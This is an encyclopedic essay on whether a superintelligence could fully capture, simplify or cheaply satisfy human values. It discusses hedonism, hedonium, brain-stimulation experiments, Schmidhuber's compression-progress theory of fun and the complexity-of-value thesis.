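# Whether a superintelligence could fully capture or trivially satisfy human values

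## The question and where it comes from

A superintelligence is a mind much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Some people expect such a mind to find human happiness, fun and creativity simple, and to see the things people enjoy as mechanical procedures. Some of them infer that it could supply these joys with almost no effort, and others infer that the joys would turn out never to have been worth much.

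Two worries contribute to this expectation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described both in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) while asking whether people with vastly enlarged minds and endless lives would get bored. He has since replaced the essay with a longer series of posts, where the worries appear in much the same form.

One worry is that a greater mind is better at seeing what different problems have in common, so it may come to see them all as the same problem and have none left once it solves that one. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who has mastered the ordinary Rubik's Cube may think a four-dimensional version is a totally new problem, but a mind well above the human level thinks, "Boring, I already solved this."

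Yudkowsky (2008) put the point more sharply in *Complex Novelty*, writing that learning is fun but uses up fun. A person's first Rubik's Cube teaches deep ideas, such as the "operator", a run of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest nearly undisturbed. The second Cube teaches much less. On this line of thought, a quicker learner runs out of lessons sooner and has less fun in total. The essay illustrates where that might end by opening with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has contributed to group theory, written over three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. Now, with a suitably altered mind, Peer happily carves table legs and has made 162,329 so far.

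The other worry is that a mind could become bored by examining its own workings too closely. Yudkowsky imagines Carol, a person of ordinary intelligence, working through a computation by hand, one symbol at a time along a tape. The computation as a whole is a superintelligence having fun, but Carol soon gets bored because the steps repeat endlessly and she cannot see the higher levels of organisation in them. An autopotent mind (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for one with full power to inspect and change itself) could look at its own workings at the level Carol sees. It might then find only repetition and be just as bored.

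Yudkowsky replies that a larger mind gains more new problems than it uses up, and that it can exempt its lowest level from boredom. In 2002, though, both worries were about a great mind getting bored with its own activities. The wider expectation applies them instead to how such a mind would regard human joys.

Suppose a superintelligence is watching a woman who loves solving a Rubik's Cube. The Cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions, and *God's Number is 20* (Rokicki, Kociemba, Davidson and colleagues, 2010) proved that none of them needs more than twenty moves to solve. The methods that people can memorise typically take more than forty. For the superintelligence, her puzzle is a matter of looking up the short list of moves that solves a given position. An ordinary computer already comes close to this. *Two-Phase-Algorithm and God's Algorithm* (Kociemba) describes a program that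 solved a million random positions within twenty moves each, at about 30,000 an hour.

At that point the watcher has a description of the Cube, but it may not have a description of her enjoyment. She may like the sight of the finished Cube, the half-hour of absorption, or finding out how the Cube works. In *Say Not “Complexity”*, Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes a preprogrammed solution, which he considers trivial, from the interesting problem of how a machine could work out the laws of the Cube for itself.

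### Terms

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else doesn't meet this definition. A large company can do things that no individual can, but it doesn't qualify either because it is not an intellect. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, so the watcher might predict the woman's pleasure exactly without having felt any.

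A terminal value is something wanted for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls these final goals and contrasts them with instrumental goals, which are wanted for what they lead to. Humans often seem to want survival partly for itself, while a machine might want to keep running only to finish its task. If the woman practises for prize money, her solving is instrumental, and giving her the money would give her what she wanted. If she would do it without any reward, it is terminal. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a watcher could understand her love of the Cube without sharing it or caring about it.

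*Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, minimally defines a mechanism for something as parts whose organised activities and interactions bring that thing about. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb it before it escapes. People have used the word "mechanism" both as high praise for a science and as an insult for a narrow, lifeless view of the world. Some of the force of Carol's boredom comes from the insult. The definition doesn't limit how many parts a mechanism has or how intricately they work together, so both a mousetrap and a brain can be mechanisms.

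The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object or rule is the length of the shortest program that produces it. As Plus Magazine's *Information is complexity* explains, a string of a hundred zeros has a short description because the program only needs to print a zero a hundred times. If a string of 0s and 1s has no pattern, the program has to quote the whole string. The Alignment Forum's *Kolmogorov Complexity* calls such data incompressible.

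Description length doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. A short program could produce a table of the shortest solution for every position of the Cube, since it would only need to specify how the faces turn and then try sequences of moves in order of length. But Rokicki and colleagues needed the equivalent of 35 years on a good desktop PC just to prove that twenty moves always suffice. Google supplied the computing time by spreading the work over many machines. Their program handled a billion positions a second when any solution of up to twenty moves would do, and two million a second when it had to find the shortest. At those speeds, the full table would have taken five hundred times as long, or roughly 17,000 years on the same PC.

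Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly, without the events that normally cause it. The word comes from science fiction, in which addicts run a current into the brain's pleasure centre. The woman, for example, would feel the satisfaction of having solved a Cube without solving one. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* uses wireheading to illustrate a common mistake in thinking about future societies, which is to maximise only one of the things people value, in this case pleasure.

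### Four claims that travel together

The expectation that a superintelligence would see through human joys contains four claims.

- The capture claim: a superintelligence could represent and predict everything humans value. It would know which puzzle the woman will enjoy tonight and when she will put it down.
- The simplicity claim: what humans value reduces to a short rule or procedure. Her love of the Cube might be nothing more than a taste for problems slightly too hard for her.
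- The cheap-satisfaction claim: a mind that understood human values could satisfy them with little effort. A steady supply of well-chosen puzzles would do.
- The devaluation claim: a value loses its worth once someone understands its mechanism. Shown why she enjoys the Cube, she would have no good reason to pick it up again.

The worry about generalising depends on the simplicity claim, and the worry about the lowest level depends on the devaluation claim. Neither has much to do with the resources required. People who accept one of the four claims often seem to feel they have accepted the rest, but each can be true while another is false.

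A natural language can be fully captured even though it isn't simple. Linguists could in principle write down all of English, including every idiom and irregular plural, and a system with enough memory could store the result and use it without error. No short rule would generate it, because you can't work out from the rest of the language that the word for a dog is "dog". If human values are like that, a superintelligence could know every one of them and still have no short description of them to give.

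A wish can be simple and easy to grant but hard to discover. Suppose a child blows out the birthday candles, wishes for a red kite and tells nobody. Anyone who knew of the wish could grant it that afternoon. A superintelligence able to read the child's brain might find it out, but one that had only the child's behaviour to go on might not, however clever it was.

Things that are simple to describe can also be hard to achieve. The question "How many moves does the worst position of Rubik's Cube need?" fits on one line and has a two-digit answer, but settling it took thirty years from the Cube's introduction. A wish to sail alone round the world also fits into a sentence, and takes months at sea to satisfy. Conversely, a recording of a string quartet is a file of many millions of digits that no short rule will reproduce, but one press of a button plays it.

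The conjuror's coin trick has a simple explanation, which is that the coin never left the other hand. Many people who know this still enjoy the trick, some more than before because they can now see the skill in it, while others feel let down. The example doesn't show how often an explanation spoils a pleasure, but it does show that something can delight people who know it is simple. Things can also lose their value without turning out to be simple. Someone who discovers that a friend's warmth was part of an elaborate fraud has learned something complicated, and the friendship is worth nothing afterwards.

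Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, faced several of these claims at once after he came across EMI in 1995. EMI, a program by the music professor David Cope, composes in the style of a given composer by chopping up that composer's pieces and reassembling the fragments. Its rules keep each voice moving much as it does in the originals and put each fragment in a context like the one it came from. When Hofstadter lectured on EMI at the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty thought its mazurka was by Chopin and the genuine Chopin piece was by the computer.

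In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter fears that music which seemed to come straight from another soul might come from "mechanisms thousands if not millions of times simpler" than the machinery behind a human soul. In that case, he writes, all the meaning he once heard in Chopin would need reassessing. He had long believed that people are machines, but the prospect that such simple machinery could produce this music troubles him because he takes it to imply a loss of worth.

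Most of Hofstadter's listeners did not take that last step, and hardly anyone in the audiences seemed upset. One Eastman student reported a mood of "delighted horror", but the delight was at seeing professors shaken out of their complacency, so the report is little evidence of how the student heard Chopin afterward. EMI is also weaker evidence for simplicity than it looks. It can write like Chopin only after someone gives it Chopin's scores, so a fair description length would have to count those scores as well as the program.

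Hofstadter's later fear is different. In the 2023 interview *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he fears that AI will make humanity "a very small phenomenon" beside something far more intelligent. That could happen even if human minds are as intricate as he once hoped.

People disagree about the four claims. Some hold that happiness, fun and creativity follow simple rules; researchers at Télécom Paris, for instance, study what catches human interest on the assumption that our minds are much simpler than commonly believed. Others think human values have no short description, because people want many unlike things. Yudkowsky's answer to boredom is that fun grows with the mind that seeks it. An old view holds that explaining a joy does not remove its worth, and another view holds that some values are lost when someone else satisfies them, as the woman's might be if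 the watcher solved her Cube for her. Argument and evidence can at least partly answer the questions that divide these views: whether knowing how people work is enough to tell what they value, how much of happiness, fun and creativity current models predict, whether learning how a pleasure works weakens it, and what happens to a pursuit such as chess once machines do it better.

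## The view that happiness, fun and creativity follow simple rules

The claim that human values are simple has two well-developed versions. Hedonism holds that pleasure is the only terminal value, so the best future is the one with the most pleasure. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a narrower theory that curiosity, beauty, humour and creative work all come from a single reward for learning. Hedonism leads more directly to the claim that a superintelligence could easily satisfy human values, since there may be much quicker ways to produce pleasure than living a human life.

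### Hedonism

Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, defines hedonism as the view that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in its own right, and pain the only thing bad. On this view, knowledge and friendship are good for a person only insofar as they bring pleasure. Most opponents agree that pleasure is good in itself but think other things are too. Hedonism is a minority view today. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is rarely endorsed in discussions and sometimes deplored.

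Defenders of this view begin with what pleasure and pain feel like. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* starts from the complaint that people who disagree about ethics, unlike scientists, can't run an experiment to find out who is right. Rawlette thinks pleasure and pain supply the missing observations. Someone with a hand on a hot stove doesn't need a theory or a culture to learn that the pain is bad, because the badness is part of how it feels.

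The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave another reason in *The Methods of Ethics*. He observed that people praise knowledge, beauty and virtue roughly in proportion to how much happiness these tend to produce, as one would expect if happiness were what they cared about.

Pluralists, who think several things are good in themselves, must also combine these goods into one verdict on how well a life goes, a problem hedonists avoid. Pummer raises the problem of lopsided lives, which have a great deal of one good and very little of another. An example is a life of immense learning and almost constant pain. If enough learning can outweigh any amount of pain, some agonising lives are excellent. If it can't, at some point more learning stops improving the life, and it is hard to say where or why.

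Some people arrive at hedonism through psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on hedonism sets out their argument: people sometimes act for the sake of pleasure, every other case can be explained the same way, and a single explanation is better than several. One reply is that unity isn't the only virtue in an explanation. If a soldier throws himself on a grenade, a hedonist can say he wanted to avoid a lifetime of guilt, but if he runs away, the hedonist can say he wanted to avoid the blast, so the theory fits whatever he does. The argument is also about what motivates people, which may differ from what is good for them.

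Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, and the answer affects how it could be mass-produced. Phenomenal accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, define pleasure by how an experience feels. A rival account counts a sensation as pleasant if the person having it wants to be feeling it. On this account, an engineer could produce pleasure by changing which sensations people want, without changing the sensations themselves.

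Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that different pleasures, such as those of a hot bath and a finished proof, are amounts of the same thing. Moen treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary, somewhat as sounds vary in loudness. That would give hedonists the single scale they need to talk about "as much pleasure as possible". But on this view pleasure presumably has to belong to some experience, just as loudness has to belong to a sound.

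If a superintelligence set out to create as much pleasure as it could, the result would be hedonium, resources arranged to produce the most pleasurable experience possible. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the name to a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman. A passage by Bostrom, reproduced by Pablo Stafforini as *Hedonium* from the book *Superintelligence*, describes how an AI might make it. The AI would turn matter into computing hardware and run digital minds in states of euphoria. To save computation, it would leave out every faculty that pleasure doesn't require, perhaps keeping only the reward circuitry.

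The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and a human brain runs on about 20, so hardware as efficient as a brain could run about 2 × 10²⁵ blissful minds on the Sun's output. Leaving out memory and language would allow more. Simon Knutsson, replying to Shulman, points out that comparisons of pleasure per unit of energy exclude the cost and difficulty of producing the hardware and its software.

The software may be the harder part. A program that sets a variable called "pleasure" to its maximum presumably feels nothing, and nobody knows what more it would need. "Make as much pleasure as possible" is a short instruction in English, but a machine would also need a description of which arrangements of matter feel pleasure, and that description might be long. Creating bliss in one mind might take few resources, but an AI with this goal would never finish, because it could always use the matter and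 energy of another star to create more.

People who understand the proposal still disagree about whether they would want it. According to LessWrong, some welcome a universe of hedonium, while others find it undesirable and take this as evidence that terminal values don't all reduce to happiness. Robert Nozick raised a similar objection with his experience machine, a thought experiment about plugging into a simulated life.

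### Direct brain stimulation

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University published the experiment that made wireheading seem possible. They implanted an electrode in each rat's brain, often in the septal area, and connected it to a lever that delivered a brief current. One rat pressed the lever about 7,500 times in twelve hours. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats a short daily session in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation over food and starved.

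Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, gave similar controls to human patients. In a now notorious case, one patient, known as B-19, was a young gay man whom Heath was trying to make heterosexual. B-19 pressed the button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session, reported intense pleasure, and protested when the staff disconnected him. Another patient, who had narcolepsy, told Heath that one button made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm. He explained that he pressed it frantically to try to reach one, but he never did, and the pressing left him frustrated.

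Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She came to stimulate herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, but soon demanded it back.

Work by Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, makes these cases look less strange. Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. He measures liking in rats by their facial expressions. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward systems. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many people had thought was the brain's source of pleasure. The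 rats would have starved next to a full dish of food, but they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar in their mouths.

Animals can also want something more without liking it more. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) stimulated a part of the hypothalamus that makes rats eat greedily, and the rats showed no more signs of liking the food than before. An observer who counted lever presses or mouthfuls would have concluded that the rats were enjoying themselves. A superintelligence that gave people whatever they compulsively pursued might likewise feed a craving without satisfying them.

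This doesn't refute the claim that human values would be easy to satisfy. B-19 did say the stimulation felt good. Berridge's laboratory has also found small "hotspots" in the rat brain where an opioid drug at least doubles the lip-licking response to sugar. The one in the nucleus accumbens is about a cubic millimetre. A superintelligence could presumably find the corresponding places in people and do far better than Heath's electrodes. But in the rat experiments, the drug made a sweet taste more pleasant. They don't show whether anyone could produce the liking without something to like, which on Moen's view may not even make sense.

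### Compression progress

Hedonism names a goal but doesn't explain why a person would enjoy a joke or a Rubik's Cube, which Schmidhuber's theory tries to explain. Since 1990 he has built programs that explore out of something like curiosity. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) attributes the play of babies and the work of physicists, artists and comedians to "a very simple algorithmic mechanism". One part of the mechanism records everything the agent has sensed and done, and learns to predict or compress this record. Another part chooses actions and receives a reward whenever the compression improves.

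The reward is the number of bits saved. Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, puts it in a form that amounts to this:

interest = description length before learning − description length after learning

Both lengths are for the same data and the same observer. The description has to include any rule the observer has learned, because otherwise an observer could memorise the data, count the memory as a rule and claim to have reduced the description's length to zero.

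Suppose the data is "01" repeated 500 times, a string of 1,000 bits. Until the observer spots the pattern, storing the string takes all 1,000 bits. Afterwards, it takes about 30: two for the pattern, nine for the number 500 and perhaps 20 for the instruction to repeat.

| Data | Bits before | Bits after | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "01" repeated, first look | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
| "01" repeated, second look | 30 | 30 | 0 |
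| 1,000 coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 500 bits of "01", then 500 coin tosses | 1,000 | 530 | 470 |

People therefore get bored either because they can soon predict everything, as in a dark room, or because they can never learn to predict anything, as when watching static on a screen. In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious programs for prediction errors, which would have kept them watching the static forever. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in their predictions instead. In one of his examples, an agent can open red boxes, which each contain a new, learnable pattern, or blue boxes, which contain only noise, so it only has to learn to open the next red box.

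What counts as noise depends on the observer. The digits of pi look random to anyone searching for repeats, yet a short program generates all of them. Schmidhuber also has a version of the measure that counts computing time, so that making a description run twice as fast is worth one bit. On a loose reading, this could explain why someone who knows a method for the Cube by heart enjoys getting faster. But going from a minute to thirty seconds would be worth only one bit, compared with 970 for noticing that a string repeats.

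In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) applies the idea to beauty, which he distinguishes from interest. He considers something beautiful to an observer who can describe it in few bits, and interesting while the number of bits needed is still falling. A face close to the average of the faces someone has seen takes little storage, because the observer only has to record how it differs from the average. Schmidhuber suggests this is why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day. A beautiful face becomes boring once the observer can't shorten its description any further.

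Music works in much the same way. The best next song is unfamiliar but has a regularity the listener can pick up quickly, unlike a song they have just heard ten times or one so strange that it sounds arbitrary. On this account, Schönberg's twelve-tone music has fewer fans than pop because its structure is harder to hear, and people who have studied its rules tend to like it more.

Schmidhuber's example of a joke is the remark that biological organisms are driven by the "Four Big F's": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader who expects a fourth F needs extra bits to store "mating". The reader then realizes which word "mating" replaces, so the ending fits the pattern and the extra bits are no longer needed. The fun is this saving, so surprise alone isn't enough. A random last word would be just as unexpected but would save nothing.

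Science differs from art mainly in that scientists write down the regularity they find. Newton's law of gravity can be written in a few symbols and shortens the description of every falling apple, whereas someone looking at a painting may feel that it fits together without being able to say how. Schmidhuber also applies the theory to his own life. He learned to juggle after the age of 25, and noticed in the mirror that he grinned idiotically whenever he kept the balls up a little longer than before.

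### Testing the theory on people

Examples like the juggling are easy to find and don't show much. In 2008, Schmidhuber proposed a proper experiment in which people would learn to predict a sequence of events and report how much they enjoyed each stage, to test whether they enjoyed it most when their predictions were improving fastest. Other researchers have since fitted short formulas to momentary happiness and to people's ratings of games. *What makes an action sequence enjoyable to watch?* (2026) found that the difficulty of the environment predicted how much people enjoyed videos of action, while danger had no consistent effect. What people thought they enjoyed didn't seem to match what predicted their enjoyment. That is encouraging for anyone looking for a simple rule that people can't report, but difficulty isn't the same as learning, and the participants agreed less about enjoyment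 than about difficulty or danger.

Grief is a harder case. Think of a widow playing the song from her wedding. She has known every note for forty years, so she has almost nothing left to compress, and yet she may want this song more than any other. Schmidhuber sets such cases aside. In the 2008 paper he says that a song tied to memories of a first kiss, or a hot bath on a cold day, gives pleasure of another kind, which he calls external reward. His full formula for an agent's reward combines the two, in the simplest case by adding them:

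total reward = external reward + interest

The theory specifies only the second term. Food, warmth, pain and love all go into the first, and Schmidhuber leaves open both what that term contains and how much weight it gets. This is reasonable for a theory of curiosity, but as a theory of everything people value, it gives a short formula for one part and leaves the rest unspecified.

Schmidhuber's view doesn't easily explain why people enjoy repetition, even in music. Children ask for the same bedtime story every night. In *Extreme Re-listening*, Frederick Conrad and colleagues (2018) surveyed about two hundred people on the song they were playing most, and many had played theirs hundreds of times. Schmidhuber could answer that memory fades, or that a listener finds a new detail on each hearing. This is plausible for a symphony, but less so for a three-minute pop song that someone has already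 played hundreds of times.

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, suggests another amendment, which adds a second rule to compression progress. Because people discount future rewards so steeply, they also like rewards structured to keep them from being satisfied too soon, often more than they like compression progress. That might help explain why a good thriller withholds its solution.

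People also have fun in company. The psychologist Robert Provine found that students who kept diaries laughed about thirty times as often with others as alone. When his team listened in on conversations, most of the laughter followed remarks like "I'll see you guys later", which contain no hidden pattern to discover. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) discusses social accounts of interest, and replies that an agent admiring another's achievement is still judging what it could learn from that achievement. This may be true of admiration, but it doesn't explain why two friends laugh as they say goodbye.

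The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live from a talk Schmidhuber gave on his compression theory, says he opened with a joke about three condemned prisoners. The German's last wish is to give a speech, and the Englishman's is to be executed before the German. Compression might explain the punch line, but it less easily explains why the joke is better from a German who is about to give a speech. Part of the pleasure is that he is laughing at himself with the audience.

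People enjoy all these things although the formula assigns them little interest. The formula can also fail in the opposite way, as Yudkowsky pointed out after the same talk. A box could encrypt a million zeros and print the result, which would look like pure noise. Once the box revealed the key, an observer could compress the million bits to a few thousand, enough to store the key and the decryption program, and the formula would count the saving as nearly a million bits of interest. The box could repeat this forever with new keys. A machine built to maximise compression progress might keep using such a box and never write a symphony.

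It would be easy to truly satisfy that machine. Few people would enjoy the box for long, and Looks makes the general point that some things count as interesting under the definition but don't interest humans. Schmidhuber's defence is that interest depends on the observer, and no human can undo a modern cipher in their head. But this defence relies on facts about human minds that the formula doesn't contain.

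### Short rules and long tastes

A short learning rule can produce tastes that need a long description, but only if it also draws on a person's experiences. If the rule were the only source of tastes, their description would be short however intricate they looked. The Mandelbrot set, for example, is a fractal with endless detail, but its description length is small because a one-line formula generates it.

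Schmidhuber estimates that a human lifetime lasts no more than about three billion seconds and that the brain could store some 100,000 bits for each second, or 300 trillion bits in total (nearly forty terabytes). A person's taste in music doesn't depend on all of this information, but it may depend on much of it, including songs heard in the kitchen, the language they grew up with, and a year of trumpet lessons. Two people with the same learning rule but different lives can come to love different things, and an account of what either person loves would have to include much of that person's history.

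So Schmidhuber could be right about the rule while Arbital's *Complexity of value* is right that the list of things people value doesn't fit in one page of Python code. A simple rule would then explain how people acquire some of their tastes, but the tastes themselves would not be simple. A superintelligence that knew only the rule would know that the woman with the Cube likes whatever she is currently learning from, but it would need to know more about her to choose tonight's puzzle.

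*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that invents two-dimensional spaceships for arcade games. The program first searches for ships as unlike one another as possible. It then trains a small neural network to compress the ships it has found, and uses what the network has learned to decide what counts as "unlike" in the next search. This is a small example of a fairly short recipe producing a changing taste. But novelty and compression didn't determine what makes a ship believable, so the researchers had to add requirements for that, such as having no stray pixels and filling at least half the height and width of the image.

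Herrmann and Schmidhuber reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They point out that an observer can't decide what to study next from the bits it has saved so far, and that people often call a thing interesting because they sense there is more to find. So they redefine interest as expected future progress, and ask how well past progress predicts it. Expected progress depends mostly on how recent the last breakthrough was, and hardly at all on the size of earlier ones. Each time the observer allows its models one more bit of complexity without a breakthrough, the chance of another roughly halves. After ten such bits, it is about one in a thousand, up to a correction that grows slowly with the length of the data.

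They checked this by running every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, about 2.3 billion in the largest case. As in the theory, expected progress shrank the longer it had been since the last improvement.

How much further compression the observer should hope for also depends on what kind of world it assumes. Say the best description so far takes 600 bits and the observer has tried models of up to 200 bits. A further breakthrough should save only about two bits if the data is a string of random bits, but about 200 if the data was printed by a program made of random bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that experience supplies more specific assumptions, so that an observer has different expectations for a mathematical proof, for example, than for a noisy recording.

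They also warn that a machine may not learn from the same things a human does. A superintelligence bored by the Cube would therefore have to apply the formula to the woman, not to itself, to work out how interesting she finds it.

### Compression as a test of creativity

Yoshinori Nomura has tried to turn the link between compression and creativity into a test that gives a yes or no for each case. Nomura (2026), in *Creative Integration*, considers ideas that resolve a conflict between two others, and counts such an idea as creative if

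description length before ÷ description length after > 1

True description length can't be computed in general, so Nomura counts principles, parameters, exceptions and rules for which account applies where. Before Maxwell, physicists had five or six separate laws for electricity and magnetism, and explained the same current differently depending on whether the magnet or the wire was moving. Maxwell's theory has four equations and no such exception. It also predicted that light is an electromagnetic wave, which was not one of its assumptions.

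A case must pass four checks: the conflict is real, the two sides compete, the new account is shorter because of a genuine discovery, and the reduction in length comes from the conflict itself. A policy that sorts AI models into release tiers fails the fourth check. It replaces many separate decisions with one document, but the dilemma between releasing a model and preventing harm recurs at the boundary of every tier.

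Nomura assembled 201 cases from 61 fields, including 52 cases that were creative by the criterion, and had language models apply the checks without seeing the answers. The models accepted 86.5% of the creative cases and rejected 98.6% of the others. When Nomura had fifty cases rewritten in different words, the comparison came out the same way 85% of the time, below the 90% pass mark he had set in advance, mostly because of borderline cases. A single curator did most of the labelling, so high agreement partly means that the models can follow that curator's rules.

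Nomura conjectures that all genuine creativity has this form, and invites counterexamples. A lullaby made up for a restless baby might be one, since it doesn't clearly resolve any conflict.

Even within science, the result depends heavily on how someone describes the case. The complex numbers pass the test when described as a way of uniting algebra and geometry, but fail when described as a patch for equations like x² + 1 = 0, which have no ordinary solution, because the patch only supplies a missing ingredient. Nomura also tried to automate the judgement fully by converting cases into graphs and calculating the result, but this didn't reliably reproduce the verdicts. The criterion fits on one line, but so far applying it has required a reader, human or machine, who already knows a good deal about the subject.

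## The view that human values have no short description

Supporters of the complexity of value thesis hold that human values have a high description length, so any rule that fits on a page leaves out something that matters. Nomura's criterion fits on one line only because its readers fill in what it leaves unstated, and supporters of the thesis think this is true of every short rule for what people care about.

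Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others wrote up the thesis, frames it as a problem in programming an AI. According to the thesis, if programmers have to finish the AI's goals before they switch it on, and it can't learn anything more from humans afterwards, it will act acceptably only if those goals contain a large amount of data. This goes beyond Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Even if Bostrom is right, good goals could be short, and a kind AI might then need hardly more code than one that makes as many diamonds as possible.

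Yudkowsky and his co-writers contrast values with factual knowledge, which they think has a simple core of preferring explanations that are simple and fit the evidence. Human ancestors needed something like that core to work out where fruit grew and who was plotting against them, and their descendants used it to discover general relativity. If values had a similar core, an AI that learned to behave well on a few kinds of problem would probably behave well on new kinds too. Without such a core, a new problem may depend on some fact about human wishes that the old problems never involved.

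### Many things valued for themselves

In *Ethics* (1973), the philosopher William Frankena listed the things that people seem to value for their own sake. It is one of the most comprehensive such lists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. The list has eighteen entries followed by "etc.", including pleasure and happiness but also truth, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, self-expression, safety, adventure and a good name.

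Frankena's list is under a thousand characters long, so the view that human values have no short description depends on the entries being much harder to define than to name. Someone who counts the blades of grass on a lawn gains knowledge, and a well-run gang of thieves cooperates, but few people would want a future full of either. A definition would have to separate the valuable forms of knowledge and cooperation from the rest.

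A description of human values would also have to specify how much of one good is worth giving up for another. These rates of exchange change, so the description would need more than the seventeen numbers that would be enough to compare all eighteen entries at fixed rates. For example, a sailor may gladly trade safety for adventure at twenty and refuse the same trade at forty with a child on board.

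A hedonist will reply that people want the other seventeen entries for the happiness they bring. Arbital's answer is to consider other ways of producing that happiness. An AI that cared only about happiness but could make only small changes to society might well give people more freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier. A very powerful one would have no reason to provide freedom, because it could produce far more happiness by making hedonium. Sidgwick's observation that people praise knowledge and virtue roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce therefore does little to settle the dispute. Knowledge, virtue and happiness mostly occur together in ordinary life, so hedonists and their opponents would both expect that pattern.

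Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains how people could have come to have so many separate desires. Natural selection favours genes only for leaving more copies of themselves. An animal that understood this could in principle have a single desire, to spread its genes, and work out from that what to do. It would eat because food helps it to reproduce, and it would not invent condoms.

No brain had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. An ape can't foresee that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring. Genes that made fatty food taste good spread anyway, and so did genes that made it rewarding to help siblings, win allies and find things out. Yudkowsky describes this as the single goal of reproduction having "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". When humans became able to plan far ahead, they used the ability to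 get more of these rewards, whether or not the rewards still helped them reproduce.

People want many things for their own sake, which answers the objection that reproduction is the real goal and desires are only means to it. A woman who learns that chocolate no longer helps her reproduce doesn't stop liking chocolate. The chess computer Deep Blue judged positions by about 8,000 features, all of them there to help it win, and its programmers could have thrown the features out if they had found a better way to win. But if Deep Blue had cared about the features for themselves and been indifferent to winning, the features would have been its values, and people are in that position with their desires.

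This history makes it plausible that humans have many values, but it doesn't show how many, and the "thousand shards" are a figure of speech. Evolution could also have produced a few broad drives and left the rest to be learned, as Schmidhuber thinks it did with curiosity. Yudkowsky thinks human curiosity is more specialised than that, since it responds to particular features of a problem.

### The discovery pill

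*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, another of Yudkowsky's 2007 essays, describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible, but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. Each was surprised by the other's attitude.

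They agreed on what the pill would do. If happiness were the only thing Yudkowsky valued, more happiness from the pill would be a reason to take it, but he treats it as a reason not to. He points out that reducing all values to happiness requires showing that happiness is the only result people care about, not just the most important one.

Yudkowsky doesn't think discoveries or works of art have value without anyone to enjoy them. He wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. A machine that measured only the joy, or counted only the discoveries, would miss part of what he wants.

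One commenter on the essay replied that if Yudkowsky values real discovery, valuing it must make him happy. But like the hedonist's explanations of the soldier and the grenade, this would fit any choice. A better hedonist reply is that people often want things that aren't good for them, so Yudkowsky's refusal shows only what he wants. That may save hedonism as a theory of what is good for people, but it doesn't support the simplicity claim, which is about what people value, because it concedes that Yudkowsky values something besides pleasure.

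The exchange records only one man's refusal, and Stock evidently felt differently. It is good evidence that some people have at least two terminal values, but not that they have many.

### Trying to specify worthwhile happiness

In an Arbital thought experiment about how such a list might grow, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes ways to produce it, and each proposal turns out to lack something.

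The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs, each receiving high rewards. Each program only adjusts its estimates of which action earns the most reward, and could fit in a few dozen lines of code. The correction is that happiness requires someone to experience it.

Next the AI suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. There is now a person who may feel wonderful, but nothing is happening in their life to feel wonderful about. The correction adds that happiness should come from doing and experiencing things.

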